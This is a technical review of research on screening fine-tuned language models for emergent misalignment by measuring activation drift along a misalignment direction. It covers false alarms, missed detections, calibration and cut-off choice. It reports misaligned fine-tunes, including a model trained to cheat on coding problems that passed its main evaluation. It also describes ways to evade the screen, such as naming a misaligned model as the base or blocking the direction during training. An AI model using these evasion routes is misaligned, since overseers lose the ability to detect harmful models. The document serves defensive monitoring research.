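| Model | Misaligned answers, dangerous training | Misaligned answers, harmless training | Harmless drift as a share of dangerous drift | Predicted misalignment rate, dangerous | Predicted misalignment rate, harmless |
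|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.4% | 0% | about 36% | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.2% | 0% | 72% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4% | 0.46% | 65% | 6.4% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0% | about 31% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

The harmless runs produced one misaligned answer in total, from Qwen, but they moved the models' activations considerably. Harmless and dangerous training both moved them along the dominant drift axis, so a score based on that axis would put the harmless LLaMA derivative not far below the dangerous one. Relative to activation length, harmless training moved LLaMA further (about 0.41) than dangerous training moved Mistral (0.23), Qwen (0.28) or Gemma (0.39). A cut-off based on any of those three models would therefore flag the harmless LLaMA derivative.

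The random forest that combines all seven traits did much better, flagging none of the 12 finished harmless models. In LLaMA, harmless drift was 72% as long as dangerous drift, but the predicted misalignment rate was 21% as high. Over all 312 checkpoints, the forest flagged 2 of 216 safe ones and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. All six misses had misalignment rates between 6.06% and 8.33%, just above the 6% threshold.

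The ridge regression results are more relevant here because the method amounts to a single direction with a cut-off. Within each model, it ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.993. But it flagged 53 of the 216 safe checkpoints, including all 45 in Mistral, and missed all eight dangerous ones in Qwen. These errors came from cut-offs that were too low for Mistral and too high for Qwen.

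This is encouraging for a tester who can set the cut-off with suitable controls. However, GPT-4o wrote the harmless answers to be safety-conscious, so training on them may have made the models more cautious than before. Most harmless training data does not teach caution, so a model fine-tuned on neutral sports stories might score closer to the dangerous models.

### Longer harmless training

Training length can cause a false alarm even when the topics don't overlap. Nghiem and colleagues trained their four models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, for 626 steps, about five times as long as their main runs. The misalignment rate stayed below 6% in all four models throughout training, but an alarm that used only the distance moved along the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

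They corrected this by giving the alarm two more inputs, the number of training steps and the distance moved per step, and by adding a long harmless run on a different dataset, Bitext, to the calibration data. The corrected alarm flagged no Alpaca checkpoints in LLaMA, Mistral or Qwen and 2.8% in Gemma. It still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. The alarm fires when the estimated probability of danger exceeds 50%, and the results were sensitive to that cut-off. A cut-off of 40% would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless checkpoints, and one of 60% would have missed 26% of LLaMA's dangerous ones.

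Adding more directions did not help here. A logistic regression on all seven traits and the step count, calibrated on the same data, flagged 95% of the harmless checkpoints in LLaMA, 47% in Qwen and 33% in Gemma. A random forest with the same inputs did well in three models but flagged 49% of them in Gemma. The seven traits had separated harmless from dangerous training in short runs, but the pattern that distinguished the two evidently changed in longer runs.

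### How far the assistant moves compared with other roles

In a preliminary study of persona geometry from August 2026, researchers looked for a measure that ignores the common shift. They compared published model organisms from several model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, with the models they started from. Both models in each pair played the same 48 to 200 roles, depending on the family, and the researchers averaged each model's activations over its answers in each role. The difference between the two averages gave one shift per role.

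A single average shift accounted for most of the movement in every organism, and no role moved in the opposite direction. The same kind of shift appeared in a control fine-tune that had stayed aligned and coherent. The researchers therefore attribute the shift to narrow fine-tuning in general and say it is not definitive evidence that a model is corrupted.

How far the assistant moved relative to the other roles was more informative. Let $u_r^B$ and $u_r^D$ be the average activations for role $r$ in the base model and the derivative, and let $a$ be a unit vector along the base model's assistant axis, pointing toward the assistant. The excess for role $r$ is

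$$e_r = (u_r^D - u_r^B)\cdot a \;-\; \operatorname{median}_{q}\bigl[(u_q^D - u_q^B)\cdot a\bigr],$$

where the median runs over all the roles $q$. Any shift that every role shares cancels out. Suppose that in one derivative the typical role moves by −4 and the assistant by −4.2, while in another the typical role moves by −2 and the assistant by −5. The assistant's own movement is similar in the two, but its excess is −0.2 in the first and −3 in the second.

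In every family, organisms with a more negative assistant excess had higher misalignment rates. The order did not depend much on the choice of roles. When the researchers recomputed the excess with 1,000 random halves of the cast, the relationship kept its sign 99.9% of the time. But each family had only three to five organisms, only Qwen had enough for a significance test, and the study had two controls in total. The researchers also tried many other geometric measures, and none of those correlations remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They call the results suggestive but not conclusive.

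The second control was not misaligned, but a mismatch in prompt format made it incoherent, and its assistant axis had turned as far as those of the misaligned organisms. A tester who gets a surprisingly high score should therefore check that the prompts follow the chat format the derivative was trained on. If they do not, the tester can rerun both models in that format.

### Harmless data and harmful models

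Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because a model fine-tuned on harmless data can still be misaligned. Nine Mistral checkpoints from the mathematics runs of Nghiem and colleagues had misalignment rates above 6%.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) links such cases to drift. The researchers measured how fine-tuning changed the last-token activation on each training prompt, then averaged the changes. The screening test computes drift in the same way, but not on training prompts. When the researchers added this average to the base model's activations at every layer, the model gave significantly more misaligned answers to prompts from a different domain than it did with a random vector. A drift of this kind can therefore itself cause harmful behavior.

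The harm may also be limited to certain subjects. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful raised average misalignment scores in many categories. In Qwen3-14B, the increases were relatively large for disinformation, cyber and fraud. On copyright, however, both Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B became safer on average. A short set of general questions could easily miss changes like these.

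Testers therefore also need to judge the answers of their benign controls. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes 104 control adapters, each matched to a harmful one in prompts, domain and format. On average, the controls' behavior hardly changed (−0.023 on the benchmark's overall scale). But one, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, reached 0.275, while no other exceeded 0.090.

One misaligned control can hide a misaligned derivative. Suppose four controls have projections of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. A derivative with a projection of 0.9 is 9.8 standard deviations above their mean. If the tester unknowingly adds a misaligned control with a projection of 1.0, the mean rises to 0.28 and the standard deviation to 0.41. The same derivative is then only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

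### Correcting for the harmless part of the drift

The most useful correction is to use controls that match the derivative's training method and length. The Alpaca experiment supports matching for length, at least for an alarm based on the dominant axis, although it combined a long control run with the step count and did not test them separately. The reason to match for method is that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce different drift, but nobody has yet shown that doing so lowers the false positive rate of a projection test. Each control requires a training run and a set of judged answers, and the tester has to know how the developer trained the derivative. The tester can read the rank from a LoRA adapter, but the number of steps and the learning rate may be unavailable, and a developer could misreport them.

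A tester who has controls can subtract their average drift $\bar\Delta_0$ from the derivative's drift before projecting it. This requires almost no computation, but it only subtracts the controls' average projection from the derivative's score, so it cannot change the order of derivatives that share one set of controls. A heavily trained harmless derivative still scores above a lightly trained misaligned one. The subtraction can correct the order only if each derivative has its own controls, matched to its topic and training length. Even then, there may not be much left to detect. In LLaMA's sports runs, subtracting the harmless drift would leave 28% of the dangerous drift if the two pointed in exactly the same direction.

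A stronger version removes the direction of harmless drift from $v$. If $u$ is a unit vector along $\bar\Delta_0$, the new direction is $v - (v\cdot u)\,u$, rescaled to length 1. Harmless drift along $u$ then adds nothing to the score, however long training lasts. But misaligned models may also move mostly along $u$. In LLaMA and Gemma, harmless and harmful drift both have cosines of about 0.98 with the dominant axis, so removing that axis would leave only about a fifth of the harmful drift's length in the seven-trait space.

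Removing only the assistant direction may be less damaging. Nadaf removed it from his subspace before blocking the subspace during harmful fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate was still zero, so blocking the rest of the subspace was enough to prevent misalignment. He did not test whether the corrected subspace detects misaligned models, and the findings on the assistant persona feature suggest that it would lose some of the signal.

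None of the studies described here has tested either kind of subtraction on projection scores for new derivatives. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's researchers, who selected the assistant persona feature by comparison with controls, and from Vetter and colleagues, who selected features this way in four open models. These comparisons found features that influence behavior, but did not show that fewer harmless models get flagged.

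Researchers have tested using several directions more thoroughly than comparing roles, with good results in the matched sports runs and poor ones in the long Alpaca runs. The extra projections add almost no computation, but someone has to train and judge enough example runs to fit the regression, including long harmless ones. The only evidence for comparing roles comes from the small persona-geometry study. That method also requires both models to write answers in dozens of roles, which loses much of the efficiency that makes the projection test attractive. It would make more sense as a second check on derivatives that have already scored high.

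### Recognizing a false alarm

If generic drift is causing a false alarm, the score should rise with the amount of training. If the developer has released intermediate checkpoints, the tester can score each one and compare it with benign controls at the same step. If only the finished derivative is available, the tester can plot projection against drift length for benign controls trained for different lengths. If the derivative lies on the controls' line, its score is about what harmless training of that strength would produce.

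A derivative that lies on the line could still be misaligned, because the misaligned LLaMA and Gemma models would lie close to it too. The tester therefore also has to read the derivative's answers. If a judge examines 300 independent answers and finds none misaligned, the true rate is probably below 1%. The questions should cover the subject of the fine-tuning, unrelated subjects, and categories such as fraud and cyber.

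If a model's answers show no misbehavior and its score matches those of equally trained controls, the high score is probably a false alarm. If the answers show no misbehavior but the score is well above the controls' scores, the model may still be misaligned. The model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding problems passed their main evaluation but misbehaved on others.

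## Misaligned fine-tunes that score low

A misaligned derivative passes the screen if its drift has too small a component along the misalignment direction. This can happen when the developer mixes harmful examples with ordinary data, which leaves fainter traces. It can also happen when the training methods differ. Many of the known misaligned models used to compute the directions were trained with LoRA, whereas the developer of a derivative may have updated all the weights.

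### Insecure code under two training methods

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They derived the misalignment direction from LoRA models' misaligned and aligned answers. The drift in activations pointed toward misalignment under LoRA, though less so at higher ranks, and away from it under full fine-tuning.

| Training | Cosine of drift with the direction | Misaligned answers |
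|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The fully fine-tuned models were not misaligned, so their negative scores are correct. Their misalignment rate was 0.16 percentage points above that of models fully fine-tuned on secure code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the LoRA models, the cosine and the misalignment rate fell together, as they should if the screen works. But each LoRA row comes from a single training run, and the direction came from LoRA models trained on the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

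Answers written in code could hide misalignment from the judge, so Drake and Eberstadt asked the coding version of the model to reason step by step. This raised the share of prose answers after full fine-tuning from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. In the main model, varying the learning rate and training for up to three passes over the data never produced more than 1.6% misaligned answers.

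They attribute the difference to capacity. A low-rank adapter has little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses a harmful persona that the model can already represent. Full fine-tuning has enough room to learn the skill by itself. As evidence, they measured how the training loss on insecure code changed as they pushed activations along the misalignment direction. At the start of training the slope was −0.52, so moving toward misalignment reduced the loss. The slope was −0.37 for secure code and about zero for a random direction. After full fine-tuning, the slope for insecure code was −0.004, so moving toward misalignment barely changed the loss.

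Full fine-tuning and high LoRA ranks can still produce misaligned models. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code, and Nghiem and colleagues found that models with 7 to 9 billion parameters became more misaligned as the rank rose. Even for Qwen2.5-32B, about 22% of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, compared with about 1% after good medical advice.

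Those medical models are the ones that could show whether the screen misses a misaligned fine-tune, but Drake and Eberstadt do not report the cosine similarity between the models' activation drift and the misalignment direction. They did find that bad medical training moved activations much more along a misalignment axis than along an unrelated one, and that good medical training had a much weaker effect. This makes a low score less likely, at least when the direction comes from medical models.

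The loss slope may be a useful alternative for full fine-tunes. After full fine-tuning on four harmful datasets, its size put the models in the same order as their misalignment rates:

| Training data | Size of loss slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

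Four items fall into the right order by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence. Drake and Eberstadt also call the result tentative. The measure also requires the training data, which a third-party developer may not release.

### Why full fine-tunes need their own controls

Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the instruction-tuned model against the misalignment direction (average cosine −0.065) almost as much as full fine-tuning on insecure code did (−0.073). The negative shift therefore seems to come from full fine-tuning itself, at least for code, and it could hide misalignment in another model.

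A measured drift 154 units long, with a cosine of −0.065 with the misalignment direction, has a projection of about −10. If a full fine-tune had this drift and also moved 7.9 units toward misalignment, as the average LoRA model trained on insecure code did, its total projection would be about −2. The LoRA models trained on secure code averaged +0.4, so a tester who used them as controls would consider this misaligned model safer than a typical harmless one. Fully fine-tuned controls would have projections around −10, so the same model would stand out clearly.

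The cosines are small even for the misaligned models, so a tester who examined only models with a cosine of at least 0.3 would pass every model in the first table. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the axis that separates the instruction-tuned Qwen from the version without instruction training. Every fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model moved back along this axis, with cosines of about −0.75 to −0.80, whether the code was secure or insecure and whichever method they used. More than half of the squared length of each drift therefore lies along this axis, which is nearly at a right angle to the misalignment direction.

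### A LoRA cut-off applied to full fine-tunes

Nghiem and colleagues tested models that full fine-tuning did misalign. They applied the monitors they had calibrated on LoRA runs, unchanged, to 36 full fine-tuning runs of the same four models on the held-out datasets. This table shows four of the monitors. Gradient boosting is a regression that adds up many small decision trees.

| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC | Missed with the best cut-off |
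|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 21.7% | 0.0% | 0.931 | 8.9% |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 21.5% | 2.6% | 0.923 | 11.8% |
| Seven traits, ridge | 31.2% | 2.6% | 0.922 | 8.1% |
| Dominant drift axis, ridge | 48.4% | 2.6% | 0.916 | 9.7% |

On LoRA runs, the random forest had missed only 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints. The two ridge monitors are closest to the screening test because each is effectively one projection with a cut-off. One missed about a third of the dangerous checkpoints and the other about half, although both ranked them above safe ones most of the time.

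Most of these misses occurred because the cut-off was too high. The monitors underestimated the misalignment rates of full fine-tunes, and the best cut-offs were between 2.2% and 4.5%, below the 6% used for LoRA. The researchers chose these cut-offs using the test models' own judged answers, allowing at most 5% false positives, so the last column is a best case. A tester would have to set the cut-off on other full fine-tunes and would probably miss somewhat more.

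Full fine-tuning and LoRA produced drift in nearly the same direction. For runs on harmful advice, the drift from full fine-tuning and the drift from the matching LoRA run had a median cosine of 0.98 in the seven-trait space, with a minimum of 0.91. The reversal that Drake and Eberstadt saw is therefore not a general property of full fine-tuning. The two studies differ in model size, training data and the space used to measure drift, and nobody has established which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

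Many of the missed models were badly misaligned. Every full fine-tuning run on harmful advice ended with 17% to 37% of answers misaligned. The Qwen runs on risky financial advice ended at about 32%, yet they accounted for 30 of the random forest's 83 misses.

Another 31 misses were checkpoints of LLaMA (23) and Gemma (eight) trained on number sequences, which had not misaligned these models under LoRA. Six different monitors missed all 31, so a better regression is unlikely to help. Some of these labels may be wrong, since each misalignment rate comes from at most 72 answers and Gemma's final rate was only 3.1%. LLaMA's final rate of 9.3% is harder to dismiss. If it is real, a model can become mildly misaligned while its activations move very little.

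A tester can often work out which fine-tuning method a developer used, even if the developer merged a LoRA adapter into the released weights. The difference between the fine-tuned and base weights is low-rank after LoRA, apart from rounding, and usually high-rank after full fine-tuning. The tester can then use controls and a cut-off for that method.

### Starting from a misaligned model

The base model may already be misaligned, for example because the developer fine-tuned somebody else's harmful derivative. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated a monitor from a clean model and applied it to nine held-out runs that began from a misaligned state. The monitor never raised an alarm, so it missed every dangerous checkpoint. The result was the same with the line between safe and dangerous set anywhere from 5% to 30%.

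The subtraction in the score is enough to explain this, although the researchers did not test that explanation. Let $\bar h_C$ be the average activation of a clean ancestor, $m$ the shift that made the base model misaligned, and $\delta$ the shift from the latest fine-tuning. Then

$$\bar h_B = \bar h_C + m, \qquad \bar h_D = \bar h_C + m + \delta, \qquad \Delta = \bar h_D - \bar h_B = \delta.$$

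Scoring a derivative against its immediate base model cancels the misalignment it inherited. If $m$ has a projection of 6 and $\delta$ adds 0.5, the derivative scores 0.5 against that base, which looks harmless, but 6.5 against the clean ancestor.

An incompletely repaired model would score even lower. If further training removed 4 of the original 6 units of harmful shift, the derivative would score −4 against its base model despite keeping the other 2. A developer could also exploit the cancellation by naming a misaligned model as the base model.

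Recalibrating the monitor did not solve the problem. With the cutoff for a dangerous checkpoint set at 15% harmful answers or lower, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, including all the safe ones. With the cutoff at 22%, it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones, but with only nine runs the 95% intervals extend to 53% and 31%. A 22% cutoff also has little practical use, because a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time would count as safe.

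It would be better to compare the derivative with the earliest ancestor the tester has reason to trust, using a direction and cut-off built for that ancestor. The drift then includes $m$ again, but it also includes the harmless changes from every fine-tuning step in between, which makes false alarms more likely. If no trusted ancestor exists, the tester has to judge the base model's answers before relying on any score measured relative to it.

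### Other kinds of misalignment

Even with a clean base model and suitable controls, a direction taken from one kind of misaligned model may not detect another kind. Drake and Eberstadt extracted a direction for each of four harmful datasets in Qwen2.5-32B, covering insecure code, medicine, financial advice and extreme sports, and compared the directions after whitening. The insecure-code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from separate training runs on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so variation between runs cannot explain the low cosines between datasets.

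These comparisons used the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, whereas the screening test measures drift on ordinary prompts, normally without whitening. Without whitening, the financial and sports directions had a cosine of 0.57, which could be enough for a screen using one to detect the other fine-tune. But whitening reduced the cosine to 0.04, so most of the overlap lies along directions in which activations already vary widely, and harmless fine-tunes may score high there too.

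An intervention supports the view that the directions differ. Removing the medical model's own direction from a band of layers lowered its misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model did not eliminate the behavior. An insecure-code direction alone may therefore fail to detect harmful medical advice.

A preliminary analysis of Llama 3.1 8B found larger differences when the training data was not advice. Directions from two separately trained medical models had a cosine of 0.85. A direction from a model trained on profanity had a cosine of −0.24 with one of them, and a direction from a model trained on malicious data had a cosine of −0.08. The profanity and malicious directions were only moderately similar, with a cosine of 0.41. If each model's drift followed its own direction, a test using a medical model's direction would give the profanity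 and malicious models low or negative scores.

That is a large assumption, because the directions came from contrasting harmful and neutral prompts, and the analysis did not measure average drift on a fixed set of ordinary prompts. A low score for the profanity model also might not be an error, since the model was verbally aggressive but still gave mostly helpful information.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes (classifiers that read activations) can detect a model whose harmful behavior conflicts with what it represents as right, but miss one that represents the same behavior as good. The experiments tested probes for intent and belief, not projections of average drift. They don't show that the screening test would fail, because any consistent shift along the misalignment direction raises the score, with or without internal conflict.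 The results are still a reason to include models of the second type among the test organisms, since a direction taken only from the first type might partly represent the conflict.

Misalignment caused by training on harmless data is closer to what the test measures. The steering experiment in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* showed that drift from harmless training can be harmful. It did not show that this drift lies along a direction taken from models trained on harmful data. If it doesn't, models misaligned by harmless data will score low.

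In the one small direct test, a monitor calibrated on the other three datasets missed all nine Mistral checkpoints that exceeded the 6% line in the harmless mathematics runs of Nghiem and colleagues. The insecure-code and harmful-compliance runs alone gave Mistral 56 dangerous examples, so a lack of them does not explain the misses. Chance may explain part of the result, because about six or seven of the 39 mathematics checkpoints would land above the line if the true rate were 4% throughout those runs.

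Behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a special trigger cannot show up in activations recorded on ordinary prompts without the trigger.

### Training with the direction blocked

A developer who knows the direction could try to evade the screen by keeping a model from moving along it. Drake and Eberstadt tried the same approach to prevent misalignment. They removed the direction from a band of late layers throughout LoRA training on insecure code, then tested the model with the removal switched off. The model's coherent prose answers were misaligned 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% after the same training with a random direction removed.

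The intervention reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The remaining misalignment developed while the direction was unavailable at those layers, so it may depend on other parts of activation space. If so, the model could score low and still be unsafe. Measuring the finished model's drift along the direction would show whether it does score low.

A cruder attempt had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt pushed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations away from misalignment during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The finished models gave 49.7% misaligned answers on average, compared with 24.2% without the push and 15.5% to 19.4% with pushes along random directions. They think that training overcompensated for the push. If so, the finished model may have moved further along the misalignment direction and would score high, so this would be a poor way to evade the screen.

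### Leaving out whole categories of dangerous data

A screener will eventually encounter a kind of harmful data that was missing from calibration. Nghiem and colleagues simulated this by refitting their seven-trait random forests without the three harmful-advice datasets (medical, financial and subtly wrong professional advice) and testing them on those datasets. The forests missed 7.6% of the 316 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5.3% of the 152 safe ones. When they also removed extreme sports from the calibration data, the miss rate rose to 68.0%.

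| Model | Dangerous examples without advice | Missed | Dangerous examples without advice or sports | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 29 | 5.1% | 3 | 100% |
| Mistral | 98 | 1.0% | 65 | 1.9% |
| Qwen | 8 | 31.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Gemma | 29 | 6.5% | 0 | 100% |
| All four | 164 | 7.6% | 68 | 68.0% |

The number of dangerous examples seems to matter more than their subject. Mistral's monitor caught 98% of dangerous advice checkpoints after calibration without any advice or sports data. Most of its dangerous examples came from insecure code and harmful compliance. Qwen's monitor, which had only eight dangerous examples in its calibration data even with sports included, missed almost a third. Removing the number sequences, which supplied no dangerous examples, raised the overall miss rate only from 7.6% to 8.5%. The researchers do not treat the number of examples as the sole cause, because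 removing a dataset also changes which kinds of drift the calibration data covers.

Part of the collapse comes from the ceiling on random-forest predictions. A cut-off on a single projection has no such ceiling. But the AUROC also fell from 0.978 to 0.674, so the monitors became worse at ranking checkpoints as well as at placing them on the correct side of the 6% threshold. Pooling four separately fitted models may exaggerate that fall.

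In another respect, the 7.6% is probably too optimistic for the screening test. The seven trait directions came from system prompts, so they stayed the same when the researchers removed a dataset. A misalignment direction taken from known fine-tunes would change, and might no longer point toward the missing category. The sports stories also resemble harmful advice, since both encourage people to take dangerous risks. Transfer from advice to insecure code would be a harder test, because Li and colleagues found that the directions for those two categories are almost perpendicular.

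## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

After fixing the direction, prompts, layer and scale, the tester has to set two thresholds. The danger line is the misalignment rate, measured on judged answers, above which a model counts as dangerous. The cut-off is the projection score above which the tester flags a derivative. By scoring fine-tunes with known misalignment rates, the tester can relate the cut-off to the danger line.

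### Choosing the danger line

The danger line should be higher than the misalignment rate a judge might report for a harmless model through noise alone. Nghiem and colleagues put that noise at about 1.4%, or one of the 72 answers they collected per checkpoint. They estimated that misalignment becomes noticeable at about 8%, and chose a line of 6% after comparing 13 candidates on their calibration data. They fitted the seven-trait random forest to two of the three random seeds and predicted the misalignment rates for the third, repeating this until each seed had been the test once. They ranked the candidates by $F_{0.5}$, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of dangerous checkpoints caught) and gives more weight to precision.

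| Danger line | Dangerous checkpoints, out of 624 | Missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 402 | 14.9% | 17.6% | 88.8% |
| 3% | 241 | 9.1% | 13.6% | 82.6% |
| 5% | 188 | 16.0% | 1.4% | 93.6% |
| 6% | 167 | 8.4% | 2.2% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 114 | 12.3% | 2.5% | 88.3% |
| 20% | 13 | 84.6% | 0.2% | 40.0% |

The researchers preferred 6% to 5% because the miss rate was about half as high and $F_{0.5}$ was almost the same. This comparison is misleading because they used the same number as both the danger line and the cut-off on the predicted rate. Raising the cut-off alone cannot reduce misses, since it never adds flags. Misses fell from 30 to 14 because 21 checkpoints with rates between 5% and 6% no longer counted as dangerous, and the monitor had missed at least 16 of those.

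It is better to base the danger line on how much misbehavior is tolerable in the derivative's intended use, and to set the cut-off separately. The line also depends on the questions. Of the 72 questions, 24 are core probes for emergent misalignment, such as what the model would wish for, so a 6% rate on this set is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter.

### Assembling the calibration set

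For each base model, the tester trains or collects misaligned fine-tunes and benign controls. The tester judges answers from all of these models and scores each model with the same prompts, layer and precision that the screen will use. The misaligned group should cover several kinds of harmful data, and both groups should include the training methods and lengths that the tester expects among real derivatives.

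If the tester sets the cut-off at the highest score among $n$ benign controls, the chance of a false alarm on a new harmless derivative is $1/(n+1)$. This assumes the derivative is statistically just like the controls, so that each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 2% therefore takes 49 controls. With five controls it is about 17%, no matter how far above them the misaligned models score.

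The number of misaligned fine-tunes tested similarly limits what the tester can claim about the miss rate. If the screen catches all of $k$ misaligned fine-tunes that played no part in building it, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. The bound is 26% for ten fine-tunes, 9.5% for 30 and 5% for 59.

Using several checkpoints from one training run gives more cases, but they are not independent. Neighboring checkpoints share their data, random seed and most of their training, so if one is above the cut-off, the next one probably is too. Nghiem and colleagues account for this by resampling whole runs when they compute confidence intervals. The persona direction flagged 64 of 251 safe checkpoints, or 25.5%. If the checkpoints were independent, the usual 95% interval would be about 20% to 31%. Resampling whole runs widens it to 12% to 42%, about the precision that 32 independent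 cases would give.

Even whole runs are not fully independent if they differ only in the random seed. The 36 held-out runs came from 12 combinations of model and dataset. A tester with limited resources would learn more from a fine-tune on a new dataset than from another seed or more checkpoints on an old one. The most relevant checkpoint is the finished model, since developers usually release that one.

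### Setting and testing the cut-off

Lowering the cut-off catches more misaligned derivatives but flags more harmless ones. To choose between cut-offs, the tester has to say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Let $\pi$ be the share of derivatives that are misaligned, $c_m$ the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost of screening $N$ derivatives with cut-off $t$ is

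$$C(t) = N\bigl[\pi\, c_m\, \mathrm{FNR}(t) + (1-\pi)\, c_f\, \mathrm{FPR}(t)\bigr],$$

where FNR is the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The best cut-off is the one with the lowest cost.

In an invented example, the tester screens 1,000 derivatives, of which 20 are misaligned. Scores are measured in standard deviations above the mean of the benign controls. The scores of harmless derivatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of misaligned derivatives follow one with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.5. Each false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

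| Cut-off | Expected misses | Expected false alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 156 | 160 | 201 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 65 | 75 | 161 |
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 22 | 41 | 205 |
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 6 | 38 | 323 |

Of these four cut-offs, 2.5 is best if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 1.5 is best if a miss is 100 times as bad. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the tester should use the error rates observed in the calibration set when it has enough models to estimate them.

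The tester then has to check the cut-off on whole fine-tunes that were not used to calibrate it, compute the direction or choose the layer. If the direction comes from ten organisms, the tester should recompute it from the other nine each time one is held out.

All fine-tunes on one dataset should also stay on the same side of the split. Nghiem and colleagues measured the random forest's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous checkpoints caught and the share of safe ones passed. It was 94.7% when they left out one seed at a time, but 71.7% when they left out one whole dataset at a time. In the seed test, the forest's training set already included two runs on the same data, so the higher score is weak evidence of how well it would work on new kinds of data.

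### A separate calibration for each base model

The random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints in Qwen 2.5 14B. After Nghiem and colleagues refitted it on Qwen 14B's own calibration runs, it missed 16.4%. The equivalent figures for Phi-4, and for ridge regression in both models, are less dramatic:

| Model and regression | Missed, transferred blind | Missed, refitted | Safe flagged, transferred blind | Safe flagged, refitted |
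|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, random forest | 100% | 16.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, ridge | 34.5% | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4, random forest | 0% | 0% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Phi-4, ridge | 0% | 0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |

Ridge regression, which amounts to one direction with a cut-off, lost little performance when transferred to Qwen 14B. This is mildly encouraging for a projection test, though it still missed a third of dangerous checkpoints, which is poor. Similarity to a calibration model did not predict which transfers would work. The forest failed on Qwen 14B, even though Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the four calibration models, and worked on the unrelated Phi-4.

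The forest failed on Qwen 14B partly because its cut-off was too high. Lowering the cut-off from 6% to 3.5%, without refitting the forest, would have reduced its miss rate from 100% to 38.2% with no false alarms. The researchers found the 3.5% cut-off using the test models' own labels, so 38.2% is a best case. The original forest also ranked checkpoints less well than the refitted one, with an AUROC of 0.832 compared with 0.930.

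The tester should also recalibrate the cut-off after changing part of the procedure. When the researchers reworded the prompts behind the trait directions, the miss rate rose to 8.8%. Choosing a new cut-off lowered it to 4.6%, which is also a best-case figure.

### When misaligned examples are scarce

Harmless fine-tunes are easy to find, but misaligned ones may be few, especially for a new kind of misbehavior. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied a similar imbalance. They trained probes on one to ten positive examples and compared using an equal number of negative examples with using all that were available. One task was to recognize spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negative examples available. The other was to recognize dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, with 340 negative examples.

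Training on all the negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The share of positive cases caught at a 1% false positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points on spam and 3.4 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain in AUROC almost vanished. When the researchers tested the spam probes on a different kind of data, text messages, training on all the negative examples raised AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share caught by 3.1 points.

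They also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text.

These probes classify single texts within one model, while the screening test compares whole models, so the probes' numbers do not apply to screening, though the general approach probably does. A tester with only two or three misaligned fine-tunes should still collect many benign controls, which give a better estimate of generic drift and of the false positive rate. Training more misaligned fine-tunes on rewritten versions of the same harmful dataset may help a little, but it would not show whether the direction detects other kinds of harm. With so few misaligned cases, the tester can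 set a cut-off for a chosen false positive rate but cannot estimate the miss rate precisely.

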